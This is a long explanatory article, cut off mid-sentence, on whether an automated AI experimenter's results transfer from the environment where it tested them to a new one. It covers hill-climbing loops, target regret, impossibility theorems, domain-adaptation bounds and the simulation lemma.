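# Do an Automated Experimenter's Results Transfer from the Environment Where It Tested Them to a New One?

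## What does it mean for an automated experimenter's results to transfer?

An automated experimenter is an AI system that repeatedly proposes candidates, tests each one, and uses the scores to choose what to try next. A candidate may be a program, a recipe for training a neural network, a rule for planning delivery routes, a molecule, or a policy for controlling a robot. The evaluator is the procedure that runs a candidate and returns a score. Because a search can take hundreds of trials, these systems mostly work in a simulator, on a small model, or on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), where each trial takes few resources. The people running them usually want to use the results elsewhere, such as on a physical robot or a much larger model.

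The source environment is where the automated experimenter tested its results, and the target environment is where those results are meant to be used. A result transfers if it still holds in the target. This definition doesn't specify what the "result" is or what counts as holding, and whether a given finding transferred often depends on those choices.

### The loop

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is a small, complete example. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, set an AI agent to improve the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor. The agent may edit one file, which holds the model's architecture, the training loop and the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's weights). It must not edit the evaluation code, which is in another file.

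In each cycle the agent thinks of a change, such as a deeper network, edits the file and starts a training run, which stops after exactly five minutes. The evaluation code then computes the model's loss, in bits per byte, on text that it did not train on; lower is better. The agent keeps the edit if the loss has fallen and otherwise restores the previous version. According to *Autoresearch*, programmerraja's guide to the code, it then writes "keep" or "discard" in a table of results and starts again. The agent runs about 100 experiments in a night.

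This search method, called hill-climbing, keeps each change that improves the score and discards the rest. *Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation* (2026) applies the same loop to a model that outlines solar panels in images, and states the rule as a formula. Let c_t be the training program the agent currently retains, Δ_t its next proposed edit, and m the validation score after an hour of training. The agent keeps the edit if m(c_t + Δ_t) > m(c_t). If the score doesn't improve or the run fails, the agent goes back to c_t. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another design, in which the experimenter keeps a population of high-scoring candidates and has a language model write new ones from it. In both designs, the experimenter proposes a candidate, evaluates it, records the result, and chooses again.

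The formula contains only m, so the loop does not favor edits that would also work elsewhere. One consequence, Karpathy points out, is that the agent finds the best model for one particular machine in a five-minute run, and people with other hardware cannot compare their results with it. Yet the method's appeal lies in using its results outside the environment that produced them. Karpathy suggested tuning small models and promoting the best ideas to larger ones. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he applied the agent's changes to a larger model with some success.

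### Source and target in symbols

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExpEvolve*, offer a notation that keeps apart several things the word "result" runs together.

- θ is the hidden mechanism: the facts about the problem that determine how well each candidate works. The experimenter does not know them.
- p is a candidate and e is an environment.
- F_e(p; θ) is the true performance of candidate p in environment e.
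- P_e(· | p, θ) is the observation model: how likely each possible score is when the evaluator runs p in e. In a simple case the score is the true performance plus random noise. A deterministic evaluator returns the same score every time.

After t trials, the experimenter has a history h_t = {(p_0, y_0), …, (p_{t−1}, y_{t−1})} of the candidates p it tried and the scores y it saw. Its belief b_t is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, given that history. An ideal experimenter would update this belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each value of θ by the probability that value gave to the latest score, then rescaling the results to sum to one. Real agents approximate this with a memory, such as written notes or an archive of scored programs.

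In Karpathy's setup, p is the edited training file, e is the processor, the dataset and the five-minute limit, and y is the negative of the loss, so higher is better. θ covers whatever makes some neural networks learn faster than others.

Chen and colleagues hold θ fixed across environments. Only F_e, P_e or both change. The difficulty of transfer then comes down to a mismatch: the experimenter sees scores from P_source, while its user cares about F_target. The natural measure of failure is target regret, the best true performance available in the target minus the true performance there of the chosen candidate p̂:

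max_p F_target(p; θ) − F_target(p̂; θ)

Suppose a candidate scores 90 in the source and 60 in the target, where the best available candidate would score 75. The regret is 15, the difference between the two target scores. The drop from 90 to 60 does not affect it, and if every other candidate scored below 60 in the target, the regret would be zero. Chen and colleagues prove that for some pairs of environments, no amount of testing in the source can guarantee low regret.

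### What the experimenter carries across

The most obvious thing to transfer is the winning candidate itself, unchanged. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports such a test. Its system, Arbor, used feedback from only one set of questions to improve the code surrounding a web-searching language model. The researchers then ran the finished code, without further changes, on two other question sets, where it still beat the original version.

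An experimenter can also carry over its belief about why the winner won. In *ENPIRE* (2026), agents that had learned to make robots insert pins wrote down how their training recipes had evolved. With those notes in their instructions for a new task, inserting a graphics card, the agents reached a high success rate. *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* (2026) directly compares carrying over beliefs with carrying over candidates. After a search on the travelling salesman problem (find the shortest round trip through a set of cities), it started new searches with a different solver or on related routing problems, using either the final code or the final written knowledge from the first search. Neither always beat starting from scratch, but the knowledge adapted better than the code in most cases.

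A belief can be true of the source and false of the target. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) found that switching off mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, raised the accuracy of a small ten-class image classifier by 0.68 percentage points. On a larger classifier with a hundred classes, switching mixup on raised accuracy by 0.77 points. In the notation above, "mixup hurts" was a belief about F_source. The paper interprets the reversal roughly as "mixup helps when there are many classes", which is closer to a belief about θ. It recommends attaching to every finding the conditions under which the agent validated it.

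The experimenter's search strategy, which is how it decides what to vary, what to keep and when to backtrack, could also transfer. *EvoX* (2026) treats the strategy as separate from the solutions it finds, and has a language model write a new strategy whenever progress stalls. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* goes further and trains the skill of searching into a model's weights, using 156,000 records of past searches across 371 tasks.

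In practice, an agent that moves to a new task may bring all of this at once. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared agents that kept their state from task to task with copies of the same agents that started each task afresh. All five agents found stronger solutions sooner when they kept their state. To find out what helped, the researchers also varied which information the agents kept.

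A frozen candidate can be used in the target environment without being tested there first, although testing would be wise. A way of searching needs an evaluator in the target environment, because it produces nothing until it can run trials. A belief can be used either to pick a candidate outright or to give a new search a better start.

### Three standards of success

When a candidate is what carries over, the strictest standard is that scores stay the same, at least approximately: F_target(p; θ) = F_source(p; θ). A weaker standard is that candidates keep their ranking, so the better of any two in the source is also better in the target. An even weaker standard is that the winner in the source beats the baseline used before the search when both are tested in the target.

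These can differ, as the invented success rates below for four robot policies show. An experimenter tests the policies in a simulator and picks policy C.

| Policy | Simulator (source) | Laboratory robot (target) | Warehouse robot (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old baseline | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| A | 74% | 61% | 66% |
| B | 78% | 64% | 63% |
| C (winner) | 82% | 67% | 61% |

On the laboratory robot, every score drops by 12 to 15 points, so the scores do not transfer. The ranking does transfer, so C is still the best choice and target regret is zero. In the warehouse, the order of A, B and C is reversed. C still beats the old baseline, but by 3 points instead of the 12 measured in the simulator. A scores 5 points higher than C there, so target regret is 5 points.

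If every score carries over exactly, the ranking must too, and if the ranking carries over with the baseline included, the winner must still beat the baseline. But the ranking can carry over when the scores don't, and the winner can still beat the baseline when the ranking changes. Scores that carry over only approximately may not preserve the ranking, because two candidates 3 points apart change places if the higher score falls by 2 and the lower one rises by 2.

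The ranking of models often stays the same on new data even when their scores drop. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give the example of ImageNet, the benchmark that dominated research on image classification. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt it in 2019 by repeating the original method of collecting pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking didn't change. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better much more strongly than claims about absolute error rates.

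In a more extreme case from robotics, *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compares two robot policies in simulated copies of real scenes. The policy that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot in eight of nine comparisons, where guessing would get four or five right, although simulated success rates differed from real ones by about 31 percentage points on average. In the ninth comparison, the policies succeeded 40% and 35% of the time on the real robot but 37.5% and 73.75% in simulation, so someone who looked only at the simulation results would have chosen the worse policy with great confidence.

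Rankings are not always stable across environments. *SHELF* (2026) finds that 24 models for representing text come out in a similar order on its synthetic library catalogue and on two real collections. But *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which studies tests of common sense, finds that language models typically moved six or seven places between the benchmark and a practical task, and that the top three had little overlap. One plausible reason is that the common-sense comparison changed both the task and the material, while the ImageNet and library comparisons changed only the material.

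Beating the baseline is the easiest standard to meet, but a result that meets it can still have high regret. *Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2026) took control rules that a search had found for vehicle routing and applied them to the travelling salesman problem. The rules still improved substantially on the baseline. In shorter runs, though, three of the four versions had a shortfall 17% to 68% larger than that of rules evolved on the travelling salesman problem, while the fourth did better than its counterpart evolved there.

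Which standard to apply depends on the decision. Finding out whether a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts requires the score to transfer, but choosing among candidates requires only the top of the ranking to transfer.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between source and target in the inputs, the mechanism or the way results are measured.

When the inputs change, the target environment has a different mix of cases, but the right answer to each case stays the same. In symbols, the probability p(x) of input x changes, but the probability p(y | x) of outcome y given x does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then has to work at night.

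When the mechanism changes, p(y | x) itself changes. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) illustrates how this differs from a change of inputs, using a system that controls traffic lights by counting the vehicles in each lane. Heavier traffic changes the inputs by producing counts that were rare in training. But the same counts as before may also lead to a very different flow over the next few minutes because the surrounding traffic behaves differently, so a response that used to clear the junction may no longer do so. This is consistent with the fixed θ of Chen and colleagues if θ includes how traffic behaves under all conditions and the environment determines which of those conditions apply. The change then appears in F_e.

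When the measurement changes, the candidate behaves as before but the evaluator reports a different result. Chen and colleagues give the example of circle packing, where a program must arrange circles without overlap. A fast evaluator may accept overlaps of a millionth of a unit, which the exact check rejects. Repairing a nearly valid arrangement takes only tiny adjustments, but these can change which program ranks first.

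Real moves between environments combine these kinds of change. The agent that had to reverse its conclusion about mixup faced new images, ten times as many classes and a larger network at once, so the reversal alone cannot show which change caused it.

### Does the effect hold elsewhere, and does the score measure the right thing?

A result may hold in every environment and still be about the wrong quantity. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) separates these problems using terms from the social sciences. External validity is whether an effect found in one setting holds in another, and construct validity is whether what researchers changed and what they measured match what they wanted to know about.

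Their definitions start from the effect of a change. Let ψ be a training recipe, a a change to it and y an outcome. The effect τ(a, y; ψ) is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. If researchers experiment on a cheaper recipe ψ′, such as a model with 1 billion parameters in place of 90 billion, external validity requires

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′)

If they keep the recipe but record a cheaper outcome y′, such as loss in place of performance on a task, construct validity requires

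τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y′; ψ)

Both equations concern gains, not scores. If every policy in the table scored exactly 12 points lower in the target, the first equation would still hold, even though the scores had changed. The equation fails for the laboratory robot because C's gain over the baseline shrinks from 12 points to 9, although the ranking stays the same.

Karpathy's loop could have both problems. An edit that lowers a small model's loss after five minutes of training may not lower a large model's loss after weeks of training, which would be a failure of external validity. Or the edit may lower the loss at every size without making the models better at the work people want from them, which would be a failure of construct validity.

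An experiment can mislead when it tests a cheaper substitute for the change of interest, just as it can when it measures a cheaper substitute for the outcome. To study how readily a model leaks its training data, researchers often fine-tune a finished model on the data over several passes, since training from scratch costs too much. König and colleagues argue that this overestimates leakage because repeated passes increase it, whereas a model that sees a document once, early in its original training, typically forgets it. Repeating the experiment on more models would give a more precise estimate of leakage after fine-tuning, but would not correct this bias.

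König and colleagues concede that the line between external and construct validity can blur. They treat a problem as one of external validity when the setting changes but the causal question stays the same, and as one of construct validity when the substitute changes the question. They set aside whether the original outcome was a good choice. Freiesleben and Zezulka take up that issue, using ImageNet as an example. Its official metric counts an answer as correct if the right label is among five guesses. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" count as correct. Five sensible guesses about a photograph of a dog sitting on a street can count as wrong if they omit the one label on file. An automated experimenter that optimized for this metric could reproduce its gains on any number of new image collections, but as long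 as each collection used the same metric, the scores would not reveal the flaw.

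## Can more experiments in the source environment guarantee success in the target?

More experiments in the source environment cannot, in general, guarantee success in the target. They average out noise and let an automated experimenter try more candidates. But the best choice in the target may depend on a fact that has no effect on source scores, and then no number of source trials will reveal it. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting loss.

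### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns two hypotheses about the hidden mechanism θ, here called θ_A and θ_B. It makes two assumptions about them:

- In the source, both hypotheses predict the same observations for every candidate p: P_source(· | p, θ_A) = P_source(· | p, θ_B). The whole distribution of possible scores has to match, not just the average.
- In the target, they disagree about which candidate is best. Under θ_A, candidate A beats every other candidate by at least some margin Δ > 0. Under θ_B, candidate B does.

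For any number of trials T, any experimenter that can run trials only in the source has an expected target regret of at least Δ/2 under at least one of the two hypotheses. The expectation averages over the noise in the scores and any random choices the experimenter makes.

The proof is by induction on the trials. Before the first trial, the experimenter has seen nothing, so it picks a candidate in the same way under both hypotheses. By the first assumption, the score it then sees has the same distribution under both. The history after one trial therefore has the same distribution under both, and so does the choice of the next candidate. Repeating this step T times shows that the final choice also has the same distribution under θ_A and θ_B.

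Let q_A and q_B be the probabilities that the experimenter finally chooses A and B. Under θ_A, every choice except A has regret of at least Δ, so expected regret is at least Δ(1 − q_A). Under θ_B, it is at least Δ(1 − q_B). Since q_A + q_B cannot exceed 1, these two lower bounds add up to at least Δ, so the larger is at least Δ/2.

The proof holds however the experimenter searches, whether by hill-climbing or by perfect Bayesian reasoning. It also holds when the evaluator has no noise.

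Chen and colleagues word the theorem as if the experimenter did badly under the same hypothesis at every budget. Their proof shows the slightly weaker result that it does badly under some hypothesis at each budget, and that hypothesis may change with the budget. For example, an experimenter that chose A after an even number of trials and B after an odd number would have no regret under θ_A at even budgets and none under θ_B at odd budgets. The distinction makes no practical difference to someone with a fixed budget who doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

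One of their illustrations is a public benchmark in which two features of the data always occur together. For example, suppose every scan of a sick patient in a medical benchmark shows both a lesion and a mark left by one particular scanner, while healthy scans show neither. A classifier that uses the lesion gets the same score as one that uses the mark. In a hospital with other scanners, only one of the two features still goes with the disease, and the benchmark scores give no evidence of which one.

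### An example with two candidates

In the invented example below, the evaluator is deterministic.

| Candidate | Source score under both hypotheses | Target score under θ_A | Target score under θ_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The margin Δ is 0.10. Suppose the experimenter chooses A with probability q. Under θ_A, B is the wrong choice, and the experimenter chooses it with probability 1 − q, so its expected regret is 0.10(1 − q). Under θ_B, A is the wrong choice, so its expected regret is 0.10q. The two regrets add up to 0.10, so the larger is at least 0.05, and it is exactly 0.05 when q = 1/2.

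A hill-climbing experimenter would choose A every time, because A scores 0.80 in the source and B scores 0.78. Its regret would be zero under θ_A and 0.10 under θ_B. A's lead in the source is real, but θ_A and θ_B both predict it, so it isn't evidence for either one over the other. Ignoring the source scores and tossing a coin between A and B gives the smallest worst-case regret.

Economists also advise randomizing in a similar problem. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, consider a government that must decide whether to adopt a policy when all the trials took place in other countries. Even unlimited data from those trials may not settle the decision. They prove that when the data leave enough uncertainty, the rules they study that minimize worst-case regret must sometimes randomize. They also cite Charles Manski's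 formula for noise-free data. If the advantage of adopting the policy could be anything from −L to U, the government should adopt it with probability U/(U + L).

In the table, A's advantage over B in the target is either −0.10 or +0.10, so the formula gives 1/2. If the possible range were −0.05 to +0.15, it would give 3/4, and the worst expected regret would be 0.0375. Maximizing the worst-case outcome instead of minimizing the worst-case regret is more cautious, and it typically leads to keeping the existing policy regardless of the data.

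### When exploring more in the source does help

Source experiments can also be uninformative because the experimenter ran the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues cover this case in Theorem 3.3. They define an idea as a high-level property that different programs can share, such as how they set up a starting solution. Suppose the score depends on one of two ideas, and nobody knows which. If every program the experimenter tests has both ideas or neither, the experimenter cannot tell from the scores which idea matters. If the best program differs between the two cases, by a margin of at least Δ, expected regret is again at least Δ/2 in one of them, this time in the source environment.

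In circle packing, for example, all the tested programs might use the same starting layout and the same refinement procedure. Their scores cannot show which of the two is responsible for the good results, but testing a program with the layout and not the refinement could. The theorem guarantees that the experimenter has left something important untested, because at least one of the two possible best programs must have one idea without the other. If both best programs had either both ideas or neither, each would score the same whichever idea was responsible, so the same program would be best in both cases.

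Evolutionary search is prone to this problem because it keeps producing variations on its best programs, so the features those programs share stop varying. ExpEvolve, the system Chen and colleagues built, therefore reserves 40% or 60% of its new programs, depending on the configuration, for random exploration. When the best score stops improving, it also prompts its language model to avoid ideas common among the top programs.

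More experiments don't help when the source environment cannot distinguish the hypotheses on any candidate, tested or untested. Changing the source environment can help in that case. In the medical example, testing a thousand more classifiers on the same scans would not distinguish the lesion from the mark, but adding scans of sick patients from other scanners would.

Recording more than the score can also help, because the theorem applies only when everything the experimenter observes is the same under both hypotheses. For example, a circle-packing evaluator that accepts tiny overlaps could return the circles' positions along with the score, so that the experimenter could measure the overlaps.

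### Impossibility results for domain adaptation

Computer scientists had already proved similar results about ordinary machine learning. In domain adaptation, a learner gets labeled examples from a source and has to make predictions in a target. For example, a spam filter might learn from one person's mail and then sort another's. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben-David, Luu and colleagues study a learner that also gets unlabeled examples from the target. This learner cannot choose experiments, but it has information about what kinds of input occur in the target, which the experimenter in Chen and colleagues' theorem lacks.

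Researchers had hoped that some combination of these assumptions would make adaptation work:

- **Covariate shift:** the source and the target differ only in their inputs, not in p(y | x).
- **Similar inputs:** the inputs have a similar distribution in both, according to a particular measure of distance.
- **A shared good classifier:** some classifier in a class known to the learner has low error in both.

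Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift is not enough when combined with only one of the other two. For any learner and any sample sizes, some rule for labeling the inputs makes the learner wrong on at least half of the target cases, with probability at least one half. (Similar inputs and a shared good classifier are enough together, even without covariate shift.)

Their proof also uses two hypotheses that are indistinguishable in the source. To show that similar inputs are not enough, they number closely and evenly spaced points along a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered ones. Because the points alternate, the two sets of inputs are very close by the chosen measure of distance. But the target labels could be all 0 or all 1, and the learner would see the same data either way. Covariate shift holds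 in both cases, since no point occurs in both environments. Whatever classifier the learner produces, its error rates under the two labelings add up to 1, just as the two regrets in the table add up to 0.10.

They also examine reweighting, a popular remedy that gives more weight to the source examples that most resemble the target. They construct two tasks with the same source data and the same unlabeled target data. Reweighting cuts the error rate from 100% to nearly zero in one task but raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other. An experimenter that chose its source tests for their resemblance to the target could fail in the same way.

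Another remedy is to train a neural network to represent source and target inputs so that they look alike. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a counterexample in which the representations look alike and the source error is low, but the network still fails in the target.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates seven papers with results of this kind. Five prove impossibility, all for learners without labeled target data. The other two allow labeled target data and concern what learners can estimate and how many examples they need.

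### Is the worst case realistic?

The theorem shows what follows if two such hypotheses exist, but not how often they do. Source scores are often informative. In the robot comparisons of *YUBI-Real2Sim*, the policy that scored higher in simulation was the better one in eight of nine cases. And if Δ, the difference between the two hypotheses about the best candidate, is only a thousandth of a point, the theorem guarantees a loss of only half that.

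Still, a good score in the source environment often doesn't determine performance in the target. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) examines training procedures that can produce many models with equally good scores on held-out data from the training environment. These models can behave very differently in use, and the paper finds examples in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that performance in the original environment cannot be used to select models for a new one without further assumptions. These findings are weaker than the theorem's premise, though, because they show only that the usual score fails to distinguish between some models. Another test in the same environment might distinguish between them.

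Perhaps no two hypotheses ever predict exactly the same source scores. Enough trials will eventually distinguish any two that differ, but the number needed can be very large. A standard extension of the proof covers this case by replacing Δ/2 with (Δ/2)(1 − d), where d measures how much the distribution of the complete record of trials differs between the two hypotheses. It ranges from 0 if the distributions are the same to 1 if no record is possible under both.

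Suppose A's average source score is 0.800 under θ_A and 0.801 under θ_B, and each trial now has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. After 100 trials of A, d is about 0.08, so the worst expected regret is still at least 0.046. Reducing it to about 0.002 takes around 40,000 trials, or more than a year at the 100 trials a night that Karpathy's loop runs. Ben-David and Urner find a related problem in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*: even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

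Between a useless source and a perfect one, source data can help up to a ceiling. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, study classifiers whose boundary between the two labels may be tilted differently in the source and the target. Ignoring constant factors, m source examples are worth as much as

s² / (1/m + τ²)

target examples, where s is the strength of the source signal that points in the target's direction and τ limits the tilt. With s = 1 and τ = 0.1, 100 source examples are worth 50 target examples and 10,000 are worth 99, but no number of them is worth more than 100. By then the learner knows the source almost perfectly, and what remains unknown is how the source relates to the target. If the best classifier is the same in both environments, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, find no such ceiling, although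 progress can be slow.

Adding more source environments doesn't always help either. *Instrumental Transfer Learning for Solution Operators* (2026) constructs a change to the target that leaves every source's data the same, because changes in the sources' own coefficients cancel it out. Only observations from the target can reveal the change.

### What prior knowledge can and cannot do

Real experimenters start with some knowledge. A doctor would expect lesions to indicate disease and scanner marks to be accidental, and a language model may have learned the same from its training text. Such knowledge can make the expected regret much smaller. In the table, someone who gives θ_A a probability of 0.9 should choose A, and by their own estimate the expected regret is 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01. But if θ_B is true, the regret is still 0.10.

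The source trials cannot correct this prior belief if it is wrong. Each possible score has the same probability under both hypotheses, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. After a million trials, θ_A is still nine times as probable as θ_B.

*Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the right prior knowledge can help a learner that has data from a source environment and can also run trials in a target where actions may have different effects. Without information about how the two environments differ, the source data cannot reduce the number of target trials needed in the worst case by more than a constant factor, even if the difference is small. The researchers call this bound conservative.

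They then assume the learner knows that each action, in each situation, either works exactly as it did in the source or differs by at least a known amount. With that knowledge, their algorithm never needs more target trials than the best methods that start from scratch, apart from minor factors, and often needs fewer. In a simulated grid world, it also learned faster than a leading method that starts from scratch.

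### Does such a short proof matter?

The proof takes a few lines, and it is fair to say that the theorem only restates its premise: if the source environment cannot show which candidate is best in the target, no one can learn it by experimenting in the source. The result still rules out more trials or a cleverer search in the same source environment as a remedy for poor transfer.

The same argument also separates learnable from unlearnable problems in partial monitoring, the study of repeated decisions where the feedback may not reveal the loss. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) sorts games with finitely many actions by how fast worst-case regret grows over n rounds. Regret is zero in trivial games, grows roughly as √n in easy ones and as n^(2/3) in hard ones, and is proportional to n in hopeless ones. A game is hopeless when its feedback cannot distinguish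 between actions that could each be the best. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) gives an example with two actions, either of which may be the best, and feedback that is always the same.

The difficult part is determining whether a particular source and target meet the theorem's conditions. Chen and colleagues use hypothetical examples and leave a full study of transfer between environments to future work.

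### How one target measurement changes the example

If the experimenter can test A once in the target, without noise, it can tell which hypothesis in the table is true. A score of 0.80 means θ_A is true and A is the better choice, while 0.70 means θ_B is true and B is better. Regret then falls to zero under both hypotheses, which no number of source trials could achieve.

One measurement still helps even if it is noisy. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.05, and the experimenter chooses A if the result is above 0.75 and B otherwise. The experimenter will choose wrongly about 16% of the time, so expected regret is about 0.016 under either hypothesis. If it averages four such measurements, it will choose wrongly about 2% of the time, and expected regret will be about 0.002.

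The measurement has to be one for which the hypotheses predict different results. If a third candidate scored 0.60 in the target under both θ_A and θ_B, testing it there would leave the worst-case regret at 0.05.

One measurement helps this much because there are only two possibilities. *Rural Readiness* (2026) proves a much less encouraging result for a learner that trains on several source environments and must then perform well in a target chosen to be difficult. In the worst case, labeled target examples hardly reduce the amount of source data the learner needs until there are nearly enough of them to learn the task from the target alone. With noisy labels, the number needed to learn from the target alone grows as 1/ε², where ε is the error the learner can tolerate, so halving ε requires four times as many examples. But learning a classifier is harder than choosing between two finished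 candidates, and an experimenter that has narrowed its search to A and B only needs to find out which does better in the target.

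## Under what assumptions do source results carry over?

Any guarantee about the target environment has to assume some link between it and the source, because source scores alone cannot show that a link exists. Researchers have worked out what follows from several such assumptions: that every candidate scores about the same in both environments, that a single classifier does well in both, that a simulator's dynamics are nearly right, or that the environments share known causal mechanisms. The proofs are mostly short, but knowing whether an assumption is true is harder and requires data from the target or knowledge from outside the experiments.

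### When every score is close

Suppose that moving from source to target changes no candidate's true performance by more than ε. Let p̂ be the best candidate in the source and p* the best in the target. Then

- F_target(p*) ≤ F_source(p*) + ε, because the two scores of p* are close;
- F_source(p*) + ε ≤ F_source(p̂) + ε, because p̂ is the best in the source;
- F_source(p̂) + ε ≤ F_target(p̂) + 2ε, because the two scores of p̂ are close.

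Target regret is therefore at most 2ε. If ε is 3 points, the source winner scores at most 6 points below the best candidate in the target, and the gap can be nearly that large. Say A scores 80 in the source and B scores 79.9. If A loses 3 points in the target and B gains 3, A ends up 5.9 points behind B. But if the winner leads every other candidate by more than 2ε in the source, it also wins in the target, and regret is zero.

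In *ExpEvolve*, Chen and colleagues use the same steps to handle noisy scores, where ε is the error in estimating a candidate's performance. This error adds to the difference between source and target. If the estimates are within 1 point of true source performance and the target differs from the source by up to 3 points, regret is at most 8 points. They calculate that when the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, 415 trials of each of 100 candidates are enough to put every estimate within 1 point with 95% probability. More trials can bring the bound closer to 6 points but not below it.

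The 2ε bound is often pessimistic because it counts losses that all candidates share. The exact regret is how much more the winner drops than p* does, minus the winner's lead over p* in the source. In the earlier robot example, the winner, policy C, dropped 21 points between the simulator and the warehouse, while p*, policy A, dropped 8. C's extra drop was 13 points and its lead in the simulator was 8, so the regret was 5 points, compared with the 42 that the bound allows when ε = 21.

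If the ranking stays the same, as it did on the laboratory robot, regret is zero however large ε is. For example, if every policy's success rate fell by 60 points, the source winner would still be the right choice. The bound on regret would be 120 points, which is uninformative because two success rates can differ by at most 100.

Source trials cannot confirm either assumption. In the earlier table with candidates A and B, the source scores are the same under both hypotheses, but the ranking carries over under θ_A, where ε is 0.08, and reverses under θ_B, where ε is 0.10. Similarly, König and colleagues argue that experiments on small language models cannot by themselves establish that results will hold for large ones, so researchers have to run some experiments at the larger scale. A condition on "every candidate" is also hard to meet when the experimenter writes its own programs, because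 a single program that exploits a fault in the evaluator can make ε very large.

### When one classifier does well in both environments

For classifiers, Shai Ben-David and co-authors published a bound in 2010 that breaks the gap between source and target into two parts. Only one of them depends on the right answers in the target. Let H be the class of classifiers under consideration. For every classifier h in H,

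err_target(h) ≤ err_source(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ

Here err_source(h) and err_target(h) are the shares of cases that h gets wrong in each environment. The other two terms need more explanation.

The HΔH-divergence, d_HΔH, measures how differently the inputs are distributed, as far as classifiers in H can detect. Take two spam filters and find how often they disagree with each other on source mail and on target mail. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of filters in H. If some pair disagrees on 2% of source mail and 10% of target mail, and no pair has a larger gap, this term is 8 percentage points. (Some authors leave out the ½ because they define the divergence as the gap itself, as *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) does.)

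The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. If the filter with the lowest total misclassifies 1% of source mail and 3% of target mail, λ is 4 percentage points. A filter with 5% source error then has a target error of at most 5 + 8 + 4 = 17%.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) outlines the proof, which compares h with the best shared classifier, h*:

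- In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So err_target(h) is at most err_target(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in the target.
- That rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the source plus ½ d_HΔH, by the definition of the divergence.
- In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most err_source(h) + err_source(h*).

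Adding these up gives the bound, since the two errors of h* sum to λ.

Labeled source data and unlabeled target data are enough to estimate the first two terms but not λ, because counting a classifier's mistakes in the target requires knowing the right answers there. Suppose newsletters make up 30% of both people's mail and look the same in both mailboxes. If the first person calls them spam and the second wants to read them, every filter is wrong about each newsletter for one of the two people. Then λ is at least 30 points, and the bound in the example rises to at least 43%, even though the source error and the divergence are unchanged.

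This also explains why making source and target inputs look alike can fail, as in the counterexample Zhao and colleagues found. It lowers the divergence but may leave λ high or even raise it. The choice of H involves a similar trade-off. A richer class can only raise the divergence, since it contains more pairs of classifiers that might disagree, and can only lower λ, since it contains more classifiers that might suit both environments. Redko and colleagues give an example in which the divergence differs greatly between two kinds of classifier on the same samples.

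An automated experimenter can apply the bound to whichever classifier its search selects, because the bound holds for every classifier in H at once. But the bound uses the classifier's true source error, which the score from the search may understate. The bound also holds with source and target swapped, so the two errors differ by at most ½ d_HΔH + λ, and this quantity can serve as ε in the previous guarantee. In the spam example, ε is 12 points, so the filter with the lowest true source error has a target regret of at most 24 points.

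*From Approximation to Emergence* also describes a more cautious approach called testable learning. The learner gets labeled source data and unlabeled target data, and must either produce an accurate classifier or reject the target data as too different. This can protect against unfamiliar inputs. But without target labels, the learner can't detect that the same input should be labeled differently, as when the second person wants the newsletters, so it still has to assume something about the labels.

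### When a simulator's dynamics are close to the real ones

A robot makes a long series of decisions, and an early mistake can affect all the later ones. Researchers model such problems as Markov decision processes. At each step the robot observes a state, uses its policy to choose an action, and receives a reward. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy's value is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount γ is below 1 so that later rewards count for less. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

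The simulation lemma limits how far a policy's value in a simulator can be from its real value. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in their work on exploration. Let ε_R be the simulator's largest error in any reward. Let δ be the largest share of probability that it puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. For example, if a real gripper drops an object 3% of the time and the simulated one drops it 2% of the time, the simulator misplaces 1% of the probability there. For every policy,

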